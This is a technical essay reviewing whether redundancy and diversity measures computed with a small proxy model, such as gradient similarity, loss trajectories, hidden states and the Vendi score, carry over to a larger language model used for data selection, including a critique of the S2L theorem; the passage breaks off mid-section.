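# Whether dataset diversity measured with a small model holds for a larger model

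## What is measured, and what it means for it to transfer

Data selection means choosing which examples from a large pool to train a machine learning model on. For a large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the pool may hold hundreds of millions of web pages for pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. The pool may hold a few million examples for supervised fine-tuning, the later stage in which a pretrained model trains on prompts paired with desired responses. Pools this large contain repetition, such as exact copies, the same arithmetic problem with different names, or the same encyclopedia entry in two languages. Two examples are redundant if training on one means that training on the other adds little, and a developer who pays for every training step would rather use that step on a different example. A dataset is diverse to the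 degree that its examples differ in the features the developer has chosen to compare.

Developers often look for redundancy in training data with a much smaller model than the one they plan to train. They run this proxy model over the data pool, use its gradients, losses or internal states to decide which examples repeat each other, and train the larger target model on a selection from the pool. This can save a lot of compute, but it assumes that examples redundant for the proxy are also redundant for the target.

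### Redundancy depends on the model

Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) found in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that whether two documents act as duplicates depends on the size of the model as well as the text. They altered each of 1,000 documents from a deduplicated web corpus in ways that mostly preserve the meaning, such as dropping one word in twenty, capitalising every other letter, or translating the text into Chinese, French or German. For a range of models, they then computed how training on the original and training on the altered copy would each change the parameters, and how closely the two changes lined up. They used pairs of unrelated English documents as the baseline.

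In the weaker models, the updates from several kinds of altered copy were no more similar to the original page's update than an unrelated English page's was, because surface features such as language and casing dominated the update. In the more capable models, the altered copies were consistently more similar to their originals than this baseline. A page and its German translation are therefore more redundant for a strong model than for a weak one. For translations at least, a weak proxy will probably miss repetition that exists for the target model, so the developer will keep more near-copies than intended. Fine-tuning data may behave differently from web pages because it is often in one language and a fixed format.

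The target model is the obvious choice for measuring diversity, but using it takes a lot of compute. A language model computes its loss on a text (roughly, how badly it predicts each next word) in a forward pass through the network. Computing gradients, which show how the parameters should change, also takes a backward pass. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard estimate that a model with N parameters needs about 2N arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word) for a forward pass and about 6N for a training step, which includes both passes. A training step therefore takes about 42 billion operations per token for a 7-billion-parameter model and 3 billion for a half-billion-parameter model. By the same estimate, computing gradients for the whole pool of data with the target model takes about as much compute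 as training it on the whole pool once.

Selecting training data can take a lot of compute. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of the same name that picks the training examples whose gradients best match those of a few target-task examples. Collecting gradient features for a pool of about 270,000 examples took 48 hours on a single A100, a data-centre graphics chip. Ivison and colleagues did not run LESS on their pool of 5.8 million examples because computing three rounds of gradients would have exceeded their budget. In *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, Yin and Rush (2024) trained more than 600 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They estimated that gradient-based selection makes the best use of a compute budget only when the model being trained is about ten times the size of the model that selects the data. For selection by perplexity, a measure derived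 from the loss, the ratio is about five. Developers therefore have a reason to select data with a much smaller model than the one they train, which is where one would worry most about whether the two models agree.

Developers also can't freely choose the size gap between the proxy and the target. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning*, point out that published model families come in a few fixed sizes, and that developers mostly assume, without checking, that the small models in a family learn as the large ones do. They instead compress the target itself into a proxy. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 target, a 1.5-billion-parameter proxy made this way selected better data than the family's own 1.7-billion-parameter model, which suggests that resemblance to the target matters as well as size.

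### Three features and the similarity matrix

Before a method can compare examples, it has to turn each one into a list of numbers. Three such features dominate the literature.

The per-example gradient is the vector of derivatives of the loss on one example with respect to every parameter of the model, written g(z) = ∇ℓ(z; θ) for an example z and parameters θ. Its link to redundancy comes from a short calculation. If the model takes a training step of size η on z, the loss on another example z′ changes by approximately

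−η g(z) · g(z′),

where the dot product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. A large positive product means that a step on z also lowers the loss on z′, and that is close to what redundancy means. The approximation holds for one small step from one setting of the parameters, and gradients shift as training proceeds. LESS therefore begins with warm-up training, a short run on 5% of the data, and adds up similarities over four checkpoints saved along the way.

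Most methods replace the raw dot product with cosine similarity, which divides it by the lengths of the two vectors. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Xia and colleagues made this change because short responses tend to have longer gradient vectors, so using the raw product favoured short examples and made selection markedly worse. Kazdan and colleagues use cosine similarity to define duplicates relative to a model. Two texts are "effective duplicates" at θ if the cosine similarity of their gradients is at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small tolerance.

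A loss trajectory is the list of an example's losses at successive checkpoints of a training run. It has one number per checkpoint, so it is much shorter than a gradient. *SMALLTOLARGE (S2L)* (Yang, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that clusters examples by their loss trajectories on a small model, so that each trajectory lies nearest to the centre of its own cluster, and then samples evenly from the clusters. Two examples could share a trajectory merely because they are equally hard, so similar losses alone don't show that examples are redundant. Yang and colleagues give an argument for treating such examples as redundant, under assumptions about how the proxy and target models relate.

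The third feature, the hidden state, is the internal vector that a model computes for a text. Computing it takes only a forward pass. A model produces one such vector per token, and how researchers reduce these to one per text may matter a good deal. Xia and colleagues used the last token's vector from the final layer and found that selecting data with it did worse than random selection on all three of their benchmarks. Ivison and colleagues used a position-weighted average over all tokens and found it was the best method they tested. Both used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, but their data pools and selection rules also differed.

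G-Vendi, a diversity measure from *Prismatic Synthesis* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2025), scores a dataset from the gradients of an off-the-shelf model with half a billion parameters. Each example's gradient contains about half a billion numbers, which is a lot to store. Random projection reduces this to 1,024 numbers by multiplying each gradient by a matrix of random +1s and −1s. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that, with high probability, this approximately preserves the distances between vectors if enough dimensions remain. In *Spokes*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) use G-Vendi with a 0.6-billion-parameter proxy to choose pretraining data for a 1-billion-parameter model. They calculate that 300 million documents and an error of 11% call for about 18,000 dimensions, but they used only 1,024 after a check on 200,000 documents. When the task was to keep half of those documents,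 95.5% of the ones the 1,024-dimensional version kept were also kept by a 17,920-dimensional version, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Once a feature is chosen, one can compute the similarity matrix, an n-by-n table whose entry in row i and column j is the cosine similarity of examples i and j. Researchers can compare two models by comparing their tables, since both cover the same n examples. They can't compare the gradients directly, because the gradients of a half-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter model have different numbers of entries and so have no dot product. Projecting both gradients down to 1,024 numbers does not help, because each of those numbers is a random mixture of one model's parameters and corresponds to nothing in the other.

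The same method works for hidden states, whose dimension also varies between models. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, list the entries above the diagonal of each model's table and compute Spearman's rank correlation between the two lists. Their tables contain dissimilarities, but this makes no essential difference. The correlation is 1 if all pairs have the same order in both tables and near 0 if the orders are unrelated. Loss trajectories can be compared directly, without a table, if both models record losses at the same number of points, because the trajectories then have equal length.

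### The Vendi score

A similarity matrix describes pairs. To say that one dataset is more diverse than another, one needs a single number, and the Vendi score is a popular way to get it. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed the idea from ecology, where the exponential of the entropy of a population's species gives an "effective number" of species. Their version divides the similarity matrix by n and takes its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ, which measure how much of the data lies along each of n independent directions. For cosine similarity the eigenvalues are never negative and sum to 1, so they behave like shares. The score is

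exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ),

with 0 ln 0 counted as 0. Three vectors of length 1 are enough to show how it behaves.

| The three vectors | Eigenvalues | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Two identical, one orthogonal to them | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | about 1.89 |
| All orthogonal | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3 |

In the middle row the entropy is (2/3) ln(3/2) + (1/3) ln 3, or about 0.637, and its exponential is 1.89. The score is below 2 because one direction holds two examples and the other only one. The three vectors could be the gradients of an English page, its German translation and an unrelated page. The dataset would then score 3 with an idealised weak model that produces orthogonal gradients for all three pages, but 1.89 with an idealised strong model that produces the same gradient for the English page and its translation.

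G-Vendi is this score computed on the projected gradients. Computing it exactly doesn't require the full n-by-n table, because a much smaller matrix, 1,024 by 1,024 here, has the same non-zero eigenvalues. The projection also limits the score to at most 1,024, however many examples the dataset holds.

The Vendi score is one of many diversity measures. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) list 21 that work on vectors of this kind and note that they can give substantially different scores on the same data. The scores differ partly because "diversity" covers several things: how many categories the data spans, how evenly it fills them, and how far apart they lie. Su and colleagues judge a measure only by whether it ranks datasets correctly, reasoning that people mostly use these measures to choose between candidate corpora. The same standard suits a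 proxy, whose scores need not equal the target's as long as both rank the datasets in the same order.

### Relevance is not diversity

LESS uses per-example gradients, as G-Vendi does, but it measures relevance rather than diversity. It scores each candidate by how well it matches a few examples of the task the developer cares about. If the pool holds ten copies of an ideal example, all ten get the same top score and go into the training set, although the last nine add little. Xia and colleagues list this as a limitation of LESS. Diversity is a property of a set, because whether an example adds anything depends on what else the set contains.

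In *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, Jiao and Xiong (2026) assembled groups of machine-written training examples that had almost the same average individual score but drew on anywhere from one to twenty topic clusters. They measured each group's actual effect by training a 400-million-parameter model with and without it, and found that the effects differed widely despite the similar scores. Selecting groups by actual effect raised the average on three text-generation benchmarks by 16.9% over the starting model, compared with 6.3% for selecting by individual scores. Most of that difference comes from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, and the difference on SQuAD disappeared when the groups were twice as large. The evidence for the benchmark gain is therefore weaker than the evidence that the groups' effects vary.

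LESS provides only limited evidence about diversity because it selects data for relevance. A relevance method needs the proxy to get right the similarities between the candidates and a handful of task examples, whereas a diversity method needs it to get right the similarities among the candidates, which are far more numerous and matter most between near neighbours.

### Three senses of transfer

"The small model's measurement holds for the large one" can mean any of three things:

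1. Pairwise transfer: the same pairs of examples are redundant under both models. The direct test is to correlate the two similarity matrices.
2. Ranking transfer: the same datasets come out as more diverse under both models. The test is to score many datasets with each model and compare the orders.
3. Selection transfer: data chosen with the proxy trains the target as well as data chosen with the target itself. The test is to train the target on each selection and compare the results.

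If the proxy and target models gave identical similarity matrices, they would also give identical Vendi scores and rank datasets identically. Real matrices agree only approximately, and the dataset rankings can then differ even when the rank correlation between pairwise similarities is perfect. Suppose two datasets have three examples each. With the target model, dataset A has one pair with similarity 0.9 and two pairs with similarity 0, while all three pairs in dataset B have similarity 0.5. A scores 2.16 and B scores 2.38. If the proxy gives the same similarities for A but 0.8 for every pair in B, the order of the six pairs is unchanged and Spearman's correlation is 1. But B's score falls to 1.62, so A now ranks as more diverse.

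The proxy and target models can give a dataset the same Vendi score even when they differ on which examples are similar, because the score depends only on the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix. In a dataset of three examples, if the first two are identical under the proxy, the last two are identical under the target, and the remaining example is completely dissimilar in each case, both scores are 1.89. The two models can still lead to different choices about which example to drop.

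A high overall correlation can also hide disagreement about the closest examples, which are the ones that matter for judging redundancy. Wu and Khosla compared the hidden states of 16 language models on web text and found an average correlation of about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences. Within neighbourhoods of the closest half a percent of sentences, it was about 0.10. Two models can both place sport far from chemistry but differ on which of two chemistry sentences repeats a third. These figures are for hidden states, so they don't establish how gradients behave.

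Developers care about selection transfer, but it is the weakest evidence for the other two kinds. When Xia and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to choose data for the 13-billion-parameter one, the larger model scored 57.5 on TyDi QA, a multilingual question-answering test, against 54.6 with data it had selected itself. They reason that selections transfer when the dot products between examples' gradients are roughly equal in both models, and they take their results as support for that condition. The condition would be sufficient, but a proxy whose selection beats the target's own has not succeeded by reproducing the target's similarities, so this kind of success is weak evidence for pairwise transfer. Selection transfer is also unreliable. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) reports that, at larger data budgets, smaller proxies beat a 7-billion-parameter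 selector on three of five tasks, but some proxies did poorly. In *SPICE* (2026), which tests another gradient-based method, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model did better with data it had selected itself than with data selected by a Llama 2 model of the same size.

Agreement in the first two senses does not guarantee the third either, because a diverse dataset can still be irrelevant or full of errors. Researchers often check whether the proxy's diversity scores predict the target's performance after training, instead of computing diversity scores with the target. Su and colleagues caution that such a correlation may come from something other than diversity that the score also captures. Ivison and colleagues found that many published selection methods did worse than random selection once the pool grew to millions of examples. A proxy and a target that both select badly can still pass a test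 of selection transfer, so the test is informative only if it includes a random selection of the same size for comparison.

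## What theory requires for a small model's similarities to carry over

Xia and colleagues propose an inner-product condition for transfer, which requires the dot product of any two examples' gradients to be roughly equal in both models. This is a demanding condition for a small model, but meeting it would nearly guarantee that its similarities carry over. To first order, a training step on one example would help any other by about the same amount in both models. Anything computed from the dot products would also be about the same, including the clusters of similar examples and the Vendi score of every subset.

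The two models' dot products need not match exactly. If the target's were all ten times the proxy's, no ranking would change. Small errors also do little harm when a developer selects for relevance. Suppose every candidate's score under the proxy is within ε of its score under the target, and the developer takes the proxy's top 5%. Every selected example then has a target score at most 2ε below the cut-off for the target's own top 5%. Diversity scores are more sensitive to small errors.

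Xia and colleagues derive the condition for plain stochastic gradient descent, in which each step follows the gradient. Developers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales each parameter's step using that parameter's recent gradients. LESS therefore compares the gradient of a task example with the Adam update for a candidate training example. These similarities could differ between two models even if their tables of gradient dot products were identical, because the rescaling depends on individual parameters and on the training history.

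For the weights of a single layer, Chen and colleagues write the dot product of two examples' gradients as the dot product of the layer's inputs on those examples, multiplied by the dot product of the error signals that reach the layer from the loss. For texts, the dot product is a sum of such products over pairs of tokens. Two models can therefore represent a pair of examples alike and still have different gradient dot products, because they make different mistakes on those examples. Chen and colleagues also bound the error in these dot products for a proxy made by compressing the target, but the bound does not cover a small model trained separately.

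### Equal diversity scores are not enough

Equal Vendi scores under the two models don't confirm the inner-product condition. The three-example dataset that scores 1.89 under both models is a counterexample. Call its examples A, B and C. Under the proxy, A and B have identical gradients, and C's gradient is at right angles to them. Under the target, B and C have identical gradients, and A's is at right angles to them. The subset containing A and B therefore scores 1 under the proxy and 2 under the target, while the subset containing B and C scores 2 under the proxy and 1 under the target.

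| Examples kept | Score under the proxy | Score under the target |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1.89 | 1.89 |
| A and B | 1 | 2 |
| B and C | 2 | 1 |
| A and C | 2 | 2 |

A developer who can keep only two examples might use the proxy and choose B and C. Measured with the proxy, that pair is as diverse as two examples can be, but measured with the target, the two examples are identical. The two models give the full dataset exactly the same diversity score, yet the correlation between their similarities across the three pairs is −0.5.

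Getting the same scores from both models on many small datasets would be much better evidence. For two examples with cosine similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2, so the score determines s up to its sign. If two models gave the same score to every pair of examples, their similarities for each pair would therefore be equal in absolute value.

### How far two Vendi scores can differ

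If two similarity matrices are close enough, however, their Vendi scores must be close too. The precise version of this result comes from quantum physics. Physicists describe the state of a quantum system with matrices that have the same properties as a similarity matrix divided by n, and the Vendi score uses the same entropy they compute from these matrices. M. Fannes found a limit on how much the entropies of two such matrices can differ, and Audenaert, in *A Sharp Fannes-type Inequality for the von Neumann Entropy*, replaced it with the tightest possible one.

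Let P and Q be the two models' similarity matrices, each divided by n. Let T be half the trace norm of P − Q, which means half the sum of the absolute values of its eigenvalues. T is 0 when the matrices are identical and can never exceed 1. With natural logarithms, the inequality is

|S(P) − S(Q)| ≤ T ln(d − 1) − T ln T − (1 − T) ln(1 − T),

where S is the entropy and d is the number of dimensions that the two matrices occupy.

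G-Vendi's projection leaves each matrix with at most 1,024 non-zero eigenvalues, so the two matrices together span at most 2,048 dimensions. For T = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.76 + 0.33, or about 1.09 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). Vendi scores are exponentials of the entropies, so the two scores can differ by up to a factor of about 3. If a dataset scores 300 with the proxy, the inequality guarantees only a score between about 100 and 890 with the target.

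The first step of Audenaert's proof allows a slightly tighter bound. It shows that T never increases when the two matrices are replaced by their lists of eigenvalues, each sorted by size. Each list has at most 1,024 non-zero entries, so d can be 1,024, and the factor falls to about 2.8. T and d alone cannot give a tighter bound. Suppose 1,024 examples have identical gradients under one model, while under the other every pair has a cosine similarity of about 0.9. T is then 0.1, and the scores are 1 and 2.8. An error of only a tenth in each cosine nearly triples the score because it repeats across half a million pairs.

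That case involves a dataset of identical examples, which nobody would knowingly assemble. *Continuity of entropies via integral representations* (2024) gives a somewhat tighter limit for any dataset whose gradients do not all lie along one line (a "mixed state" in physics). Even so, the inequality is a weak basis for trusting a proxy. Audenaert's version guarantees that two scores agree to within 10% only if T is below about 0.0074. Computing T also requires the target's own gradients, at least on a sample. A large T doesn't mean that the scores differ, either. In the example with A, B and C, T is 0.47 and the scores are equal.

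### S2L's theorem and its proof

S2L appears to offer a way around this. Yang and colleagues present a theorem that examples with similar loss trajectories on the proxy have similar gradients on the target. If that were true, a developer could find the target's redundant examples from the proxy's losses, without computing gradients on either model.

The theorem concerns two examples, i and j, and makes four assumptions. The examples' trajectories on the proxy differ by at most ε. Each example's trajectory on the proxy differs from the same example's trajectory on the target by at most δ. The target's loss on each example is a quadratic function of the parameters, with curvature at most C. Finally, the target's parameters stay within a distance D of where fine-tuning began. The conclusion is that the two gradients on the target differ by at most

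(2ε′ + 2CD²)/r, with ε′ = ε + 2δ,

where r is the distance between two points that the target passes through in training. The proof has six steps:

1. By the triangle inequality, the two examples' trajectories on the target differ by at most ε′. The route runs from i on the target to i on the proxy (at most δ), then to j on the proxy (at most ε), then to j on the target (at most δ).
2. At any recorded checkpoint, the target's losses on i and j therefore differ by at most ε′.
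3. Write each loss as cᵢ + gᵢ · u + ½ uᵀHᵢu. Here u is the displacement from the pretrained parameters, cᵢ is the starting loss, gᵢ is the starting gradient and Hᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives.
4. Take the difference between the two losses at two points, u₁ and u₂, and subtract one difference from the other. The starting losses cancel, and the result is at most 2ε′ in size.
5. The curvature terms account for at most 2CD² of this, so |(gᵢ − gⱼ) · (u₁ − u₂)| ≤ 2ε′ + 2CD².
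6. Divide by r, the length of u₁ − u₂, to obtain the bound on the length of gᵢ − gⱼ.

Step 1 assumes that the proxy's and target's trajectories are close. This is a form of the transfer that a developer wants to establish, so the theorem can't be evidence for it. The assumption is also stronger than necessary. A larger model usually has lower losses, and a constant gap makes δ large even though it doesn't harm clustering. If the target's loss were 0.5 lower than the proxy's at each of nine checkpoints, δ would be 1.5 and ε′ would be at least 3, which is too loose to be useful.

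Yang and colleagues' illustration supports a weaker, more plausible claim. They clustered examples by their trajectories on Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters. Examples in the same cluster also had similar trajectories on the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, although the trends could differ between the two models. The proof could start from that observation and skip step 1, but it would then depend on an observation about particular models and data.

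One smaller problem is that the bound can never be less than CD, even for examples with identical trajectories, because two points within D of the start can be up to 2D apart. The bound is therefore informative only if gradients are large compared with CD. A second problem is that the proof covers only the gradients at the start of fine-tuning, whereas the theorem is about gradients throughout training. Adding 2CD to the bound would fix this.

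The serious error is in step 6. Step 5 limits the dot product of the gradient difference, gᵢ − gⱼ, with the direction of travel. This dot product can be small even when the difference is large, if the two vectors are nearly at right angles. Dividing by r therefore limits only the component of gᵢ − gⱼ along that direction, and the rest of the difference can be any size.

A model with two parameters, x and y, is enough for a counterexample. Let the losses on the two examples be

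ℓ₁ = x + 0.005(x² + y²) and ℓ₂ = y + 0.005(x² + y²),

and let training move the parameters in a straight line from (0, 0) to (−1, −1). At the point (−t, −t), both losses equal −t + 0.01t², so the trajectories are identical. (Adding 1 to each loss keeps both positive along the path and changes nothing else.) Let the proxy be an exact copy of the target, so that ε and δ are both 0. The curvature C is 0.01, D² is 2 and r is √2, which gives a bound of 0.04/√2, or about 0.03. But the gradients at the start are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the length of their difference is √2, about 1.41. The true difference is 50 times the supposed maximum.

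Gradient descent on the two examples together follows exactly this line. The examples are not redundant, because if a developer trains on the first alone, x falls, y stays at 0, and the loss on the second does not fall. They are like two problems that are equally hard but teach different things. S2L would put them in the same cluster, even though their gradients are at right angles and have a Vendi score of 2, the maximum for a pair.

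The gap grows with the number of parameters. Ten checkpoints have at most nine independent displacements between them, so a trajectory of that length constrains the gradient difference in at most nine of the billions of independent directions in a target model's parameter space.

Yang and colleagues also use the theorem to argue that training on an S2L subset ends up near the optimum for the full dataset. The theorem is unsupported, so this corollary is too. Even if the theorem held, the corollary's error term would be hard to keep small, because part of it grows with the difference in size between the largest and smallest clusters, however similar the gradients within each cluster are.

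An experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that in practice, too, a proxy can nearly match the target's losses and still rank gradient similarities differently. They compressed a four-layer network, trained on a synthetic classification task, with a standard matrix approximation. Under mild compression the loss stayed fairly stable, but the rank correlation between the compressed network's gradient dot products and the original's fell much faster.

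This leaves S2L as a heuristic. Exact copies always share a trajectory, so clustering keeps them together, and sampling evenly from the clusters spreads the selection over examples that the proxy learns at different rates. This may well be useful, and Yang and colleagues report good results with it, but support for S2L has to come from such experiments, not from the theory.

### Networks that differ only in width

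A better theoretical reason to expect similar gradients in models of different sizes comes from how networks behave as their width, the number of units in each layer, increases. If the initial weights and learning rates scale with width in the right way, usually by following the maximal update parameterisation (μP), networks approach a common limit as they get wider, and they still learn features from the data in that limit. Two networks that are both close to the limit must therefore be close to each other.

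In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers and transformers (the architecture behind large language models) at a range of widths under μP to test how wide a network has to be to behave like wider ones. Sufficiently wide networks matched in their losses, their predictions for individual test points and the similarity tables of their hidden states. On CIFAR-5m, a set of 5 million small images, a width of 128 was enough for a full pass through the data. ImageNet, a harder image dataset, required about 512, and transformers trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, required about 4,000.

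On the harder tasks, including language modelling, narrow networks matched wide ones early in training and then did worse. The disagreement was greater when the networks were trained on the same data repeatedly, and their training losses then failed to converge even at the largest widths. This is a concern for proxies because fine-tuning often makes several passes over its data. Part of the disagreement is noise from the random initial weights, and averaging the outputs of many narrow networks removes it. But Vyas and colleagues found that such an average still did worse than one wide network. Averaging the measurements of several small proxies would probably have the same limitation.

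Their most relevant result concerns the neural tangent kernel, the table of dot products between the gradients of a network's outputs on different inputs. A loss gradient is a combination of these output gradients, weighted by the errors in the outputs, so the kernel is closely related to the table in the inner-product condition. For image classifiers trained on CIFAR-5m, the kernel's eigenvalues were very consistent across widths, but its eigenvectors lined up with the task differently at different widths. In narrower networks, more of the task lay along directions that the network learns slowly.

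This resembles the example with A, B and C, where the eigenvalues match but the two models group different examples together. It suggests that a diversity score, which depends only on eigenvalues, may transfer between widths better than judgements about pairs. The inference is tentative because Vyas and colleagues averaged the kernels over several networks and did not compute Vendi scores or use cosine similarity.

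Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, studied why settings such as the learning rate often carry over from narrow networks to wide ones. Their results also give some idea of what narrow networks miss. They trained small Llama-style transformers on WikiText-103 with Adam and split each step's loss reduction into contributions from different directions in the weight matrices. The 60 leading directions accounted for most of the reduction, and their contribution was almost the same at every width. The benefit of extra width came from the remaining directions, especially later in training. With Muon, a newer optimiser, only about ten leading directions were this stable across widths.

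Ghosh and colleagues also scored each image in CIFAR-10, another set of small images, by how much the networks relied on the lesser directions to learn it. Networks of different widths agreed more on which images were easiest by this measure than on which were hardest. If text behaves similarly, a small proxy will be most reliable on common, easy material and least reliable on the unusual examples that a diversity method is meant to preserve. This evidence is limited because the networks had only two layers.

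*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about whole datasets for random-feature models, a simplified kind of network in which only the last layer learns. If such a model is wide enough and its learning rate is small enough, it will very probably rank two datasets in the same order as an infinitely wide model would. The learning rate matters because the effect of a training step has a first-order part, which depends on gradient dot products, and a second-order part, which depends on curvature. The second-order part grows with the square of the learning rate, so it can reverse the ranking when the learning rate is too large.

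However, the theorem ranks datasets by the loss a model reaches after training on them, not by their diversity. Wang and colleagues note that the alignment between gradients still depends on the model, and they expect only the ranking of datasets to be stable. Their work covers only pretraining with a single pass over the data.

### Other families and other pretraining data

The width results apply to networks that share an architecture, depth, dataset and training recipe, and developers rarely have such pairs. Models in published families vary more. For example, Pythia-70M, the proxy in S2L, has 6 layers and a width of 512, while the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model has 32 layers and a width of 2,560. Both widths are below the roughly 4,000 that Vyas and colleagues needed for WikiText-103, and the Pythia developers did not use μP. Vyas and colleagues also held training time fixed as width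 grew, and they make no claim about wider networks that train for longer, as larger language models often do.

The argument applies only if both networks approach the same limit as they widen, so it does not cover a proxy from another family or one with different pretraining data. Networks with different architectures or data generally have different limits, and widening them brings each closer to its own limit rather than to the other network.

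Pretraining data matters because a gradient reflects what a model has not yet learned. Consider two algebra problems that use the same notation but require different tricks. A target pretrained on little mathematics may still be learning the notation, so its gradients on the two problems will be similar. A proxy pretrained on plenty of mathematics has already learned the notation, so its gradients will mostly reflect the tricks. The problems are then redundant for the target but distinct for the proxy, regardless of the models' sizes.

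Experiments that retrain models at several sizes usually avoid this difficulty by design. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) found that the losses of small and large language models were generally highly correlated across ten training distributions, but each small model had trained on the same distribution as the large model it stood in for. An off-the-shelf proxy has not been matched to the larger model in this way.

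*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) provides some indirect evidence on how much a shared origin matters. It compares how models distribute their attention over the tokens of 850 documents. Agreement averaged 0.89, where 1 is perfect, between models of different sizes with the same family and training data. It averaged 0.76 between models with different developers, data and tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens), and 0.79 between models that shared an architecture but not a developer. The difference between 0.76 and 0.79 is well within the spread between individual pairs, so a common architecture seems to contribute little by itself. However, gradients depend on more than attention, and models that distribute attention similarly can still make different errors on the same text.

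## Direct comparisons of which examples two models treat as similar

Theory does not settle whether two real models of different sizes treat the same examples as similar. Researchers have tested this directly for hidden states by correlating the two models' similarity matrices. The evidence for gradients and loss trajectories is less direct, though some of it comes from models that differ greatly in size.

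### Hidden states agree more on topics than on near neighbours

Wu and Khosla reported the correlations cited earlier, 0.53 over all pairs and 0.10 among the closest. They used 10,000 English sentences from each of two web corpora, DCLM and FineWeb, and represented each sentence by the average of its tokens' hidden states in a model's second-to-last layer. Their 16 models range from small encoders such as BERT, which read a whole sentence at once and don't generate text, to the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

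The measure ranks all pairs of sentences by distance, separately for each model. It then correlates the two sets of ranks, using only pairs in which one sentence is among the other's k nearest neighbours in either model. Raising k includes more distant pairs, and once k covers the whole corpus, the measure is the ordinary rank correlation between the two models' distance matrices.

| Nearest neighbours counted for each sentence | Average correlation between models |
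|---|---|
| 50 (0.5% of the corpus) | about 0.10 |
| 2,000 (20%) | about 0.31 |
| All | about 0.53 |

The bottom row is somewhat reassuring for a developer who only wants a selection to cover many broad subjects, but the top row is the relevant one for judging redundancy.

The figure of 0.10 probably understates local agreement, however, because two models with unrelated distances would have a negative local correlation, not zero. The measure includes a pair if it is close in either model. If the distances were unrelated, a pair that was close in one model would have an arbitrary rank in the other, so low ranks in one would go with higher ranks in the other. For very small neighbourhoods the correlation would be about −0.6, if nearest neighbours have close to the lowest ranks overall. Much the same would happen if the models agreed on topics but arranged the sentences within each topic at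 random. In Wu and Khosla's toy simulation, two artificial models shared the positions of five classes but shuffled the points inside each class, and the overall correlation was 0.93 while the local one was −0.16.

Wu and Khosla also tried a version in which pairs count less as they get further apart, with each pair's weight being the product of one factor from each model. Two unrelated models would score 0 on this version, and it still gave lower agreement for near pairs than overall. So agreement does seem to be lower for near pairs, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

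The averages also depend on which models were compared. Half of the 16 are encoders, so only 28 of the 120 possible pairs compare two text generators, and the published averages are not broken down by size or family. A half-billion-parameter Qwen model might agree far better with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model than with BERT. The sentences also come from a broad sample of the web, where a sentence's 50 nearest neighbours are mostly on related subjects and few are near-copies. Two models could therefore rank these neighbours differently and still agree on every true duplicate.

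In another experiment, closer to real repetition, Wu and Khosla had a language model write 50 variants of each of 150 sentences, keeping one property fixed, and then correlated two models' distances within each group of 50. The correlation was 0.50 among paraphrases and 0.52 among different phrasings of the same task. Both are slightly above the 0.48 they found across the 150 original sentences, so sharing a meaning did not lower the correlation. It was lowest, at 0.33, among sentences with the same grammatical form but different content. That is a little worrying for fine-tuning, where many pools consist of thousands of examples in one template.

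Some of the agreement has little to do with meaning. When Wu and Khosla replaced one content word in each sentence with a made-up one, the correlation between models was about 0.48. With shuffled lists of only made-up words, it was still 0.31. Two models can apparently agree considerably just by detecting the same letters and word fragments.

*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) gives a somewhat more favourable view of near neighbours. It measures how often layers of two different models pick the same nearest neighbours for a text. Overlap is greatest between layers at similar relative depths, even when only the single nearest neighbour is counted. Because this compares depths, it is evidence that models share some local structure, but not that they share most of it. Wu and Khosla cite a 2026 result on model capability by Fabian Gröger and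 colleagues, who compared vision models with language models. After they corrected for differences in width, agreement on neighbours still rose with the models' capability, but the trend in overall similarity largely disappeared. If the same holds between language models, small proxies will be weakest at judging which examples are close neighbours, and measures of redundancy depend on those judgements.

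### Gradients follow answer format

Even if two models' hidden states agree on which examples are similar, their gradients may not, because hidden states and gradients can disagree within a single model. *GradientSpace* (2025) compares the two on 500 pairs of sentences in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The gradients are for LoRA weights, a small set of added parameters that developers often fine-tune in place of the full model. The similarity of two sentences' embeddings poorly predicted the similarity of their gradients.

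*Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment on what gradients respond to. In ordinary data, task and format are often correlated. Tests of factual knowledge are often multiple-choice, for instance, so a gradient that responds to multiple-choice answers is hard to tell from one that responds to factual knowledge. Kim and colleagues separated the two by rewriting the questions from five benchmarks in each of seven answer formats. The benchmarks cover trivia, reading comprehension, grade-school mathematics, science and predicting the output of code. The formats fall into three classes: true/false or yes/no, a choice of four labelled options, and a short record in JSON, a standard data format.

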